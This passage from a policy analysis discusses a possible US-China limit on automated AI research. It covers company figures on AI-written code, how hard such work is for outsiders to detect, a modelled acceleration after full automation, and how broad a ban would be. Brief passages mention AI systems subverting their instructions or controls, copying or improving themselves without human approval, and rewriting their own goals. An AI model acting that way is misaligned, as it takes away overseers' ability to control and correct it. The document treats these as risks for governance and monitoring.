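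Combining several signs would make cheating harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking how much research spending goes to equipment instead of people, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. Auditors would have reason to doubt a company's claim that people direct its research if the company spent almost all of its research budget on chips and its staff spent their days approving results.

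### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues quote both figures, along with OpenAI's statement that staff use AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", which includes no percentage.

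In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The companies measured themselves, and they measured different things. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Anthropic would exceed a 25 per cent limit on AI-led research by one percentage point under its own definition. Nobody outside OpenAI could say whether OpenAI would exceed the limit.

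None of these figures measures how much faster AI progress has become. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so the work as a whole is only 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has met this problem, because people cannot review code as quickly as its AI, Claude, writes it. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

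Researchers also disagree about how much higher productivity speeds up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would require about ten times the roughly fourfold productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model would require around eight times. If the fourfold gain is real, which Redwood doubts, Anthropic is either very far from doubling the rate of progress or close to it, depending on which estimate is right, so a government could cite the same measurement to justify doing nothing or acting immediately.

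### What a rival could see

A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for three months or more. Automated research consists of many smaller jobs, which a company can spread over several sites and run on the chips that serve its customers, and its result may be a few pages of code. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so they could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

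The effect on progress might also become obvious too late. Chan and colleagues use a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, to compare the growth of an AI workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. After full automation, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three fields of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about 18 months. The table shows the path to that point, assuming *r* stays constant.

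| Months after full automation | Pace compared with today | Total progress, in months at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 times | 7 |
| 12 | 2.5 times | 18 |
| 15 | 4 times | 28 |
| 18 | 10 times | 46 |

After six months, a secret project would be only about a month ahead of where ordinary research would have taken it, and a rival could easily mistake the difference for luck. Between months 12 and 18, the project would gain another 28 months of progress. If inspectors needed a year to be sure, their government would have very little time to respond.

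This path assumes that AI can do all the research, and that chip shortages, data shortages and slow training runs do not hold it back. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on these obstacles mixed or missing. If the obstacles are serious, an explosion might be slower or not happen at all. CSET warns that an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

### A ban that would take effect at once

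A ban on AI systems that help build their successors would be broad if governments applied it literally. It would stop most programming at Anthropic, and Google says it uses AI to some degree in almost all work that involves writing code. A milder rule could let AI write code and run experiments as long as people chose the research questions. But OpenAI says people already set its priorities, so that rule might not slow OpenAI down.

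A rule between these extremes could restrict work that AI does with only high-level supervision. By Anthropic's figures, such a rule would have affected 1 per cent of its research and development in March and 26 per cent in August. If governments wait longer, the same rule would restrict more of the companies' work, and the companies would fight it harder.

The rule would also restrict safety research. AI systems have already found better solutions to one safety problem than human experts did, according to Chan and colleagues, and developers hope to automate much more of this work. Governments could exempt safety research, but some safety methods also make models more capable, so a company could use the exemption to continue forbidden research.

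### Chinese views of the narrower target

Some Chinese scientists have endorsed a limit of this kind. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Bengio, Russell and others in signing a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests for "uncontrolled AI R&D" and found that no model had crossed its early-warning line. Models were much weaker then than they are today, but the tests show that Chinese researchers treat automated research as a separate danger.

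Gao Wen wants to restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals, which is close to this position. No Chinese official appears to have publicly proposed a limit on automated AI research. The Chinese proposal for joint testing, as the Center for American Progress quotes it, might include self-improvement but does not mention it. Washington could ask whether the proposal covers automated AI research.

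### Too late to help or too broad to sign

Nate Soares of MIRI considers the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which talks of buying time for security measures and better oversight, too mild. He doubts that either would help much once AI was seriously improving itself. Scher and others at MIRI argue that there is probably a point after which people could not recover from a failure of alignment, and that automated AI research would make that point harder to predict.

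A narrow limit also makes breakout easier. Both countries could build the largest data centres they could afford and develop AI up to the limit, so a country that cheated would already have the computing power it needed and would have only a small advance left to make. Under the MIRI ceiling, it would first have to assemble a hidden cluster or take over a declared one, then train a model far beyond what the agreement allowed.

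There may not be much time to agree on the signs either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project with the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title. If the forecast is right, the two governments have about a year to define something that the companies do not yet measure in the same way.

A stricter limit, however, is useless if nobody signs it. Mowshowitz thinks the letter attracted so many senior employees because it asked for preparation instead of a pause and did not spell out the full danger. He would have preferred stronger wording, but judged that it would have lost signatures. MIRI's own researchers concede that governments lack the will for a full halt. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition of the threat and widening it, which is the most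 promising answer to the objection that a narrow limit comes too late. This works only if the two governments widen the definition faster than AI advances.

The governments could allow for some of the uncertainty by setting the limit well below the point of danger. For example, they could require human approval for each large research project long before AI could run a laboratory by itself. This would give inspectors more time, but it would also broaden the agreement, and companies would have to give up more of their current uses of AI.

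Companies could start reporting on automated research before anyone agrees on a limit. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their methods improve. OpenAI and Anthropic could start by adopting a common measure and having it checked by the independent evaluators they have promised to admit. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to agree on how to count automated research if two companies in San Francisco cannot.
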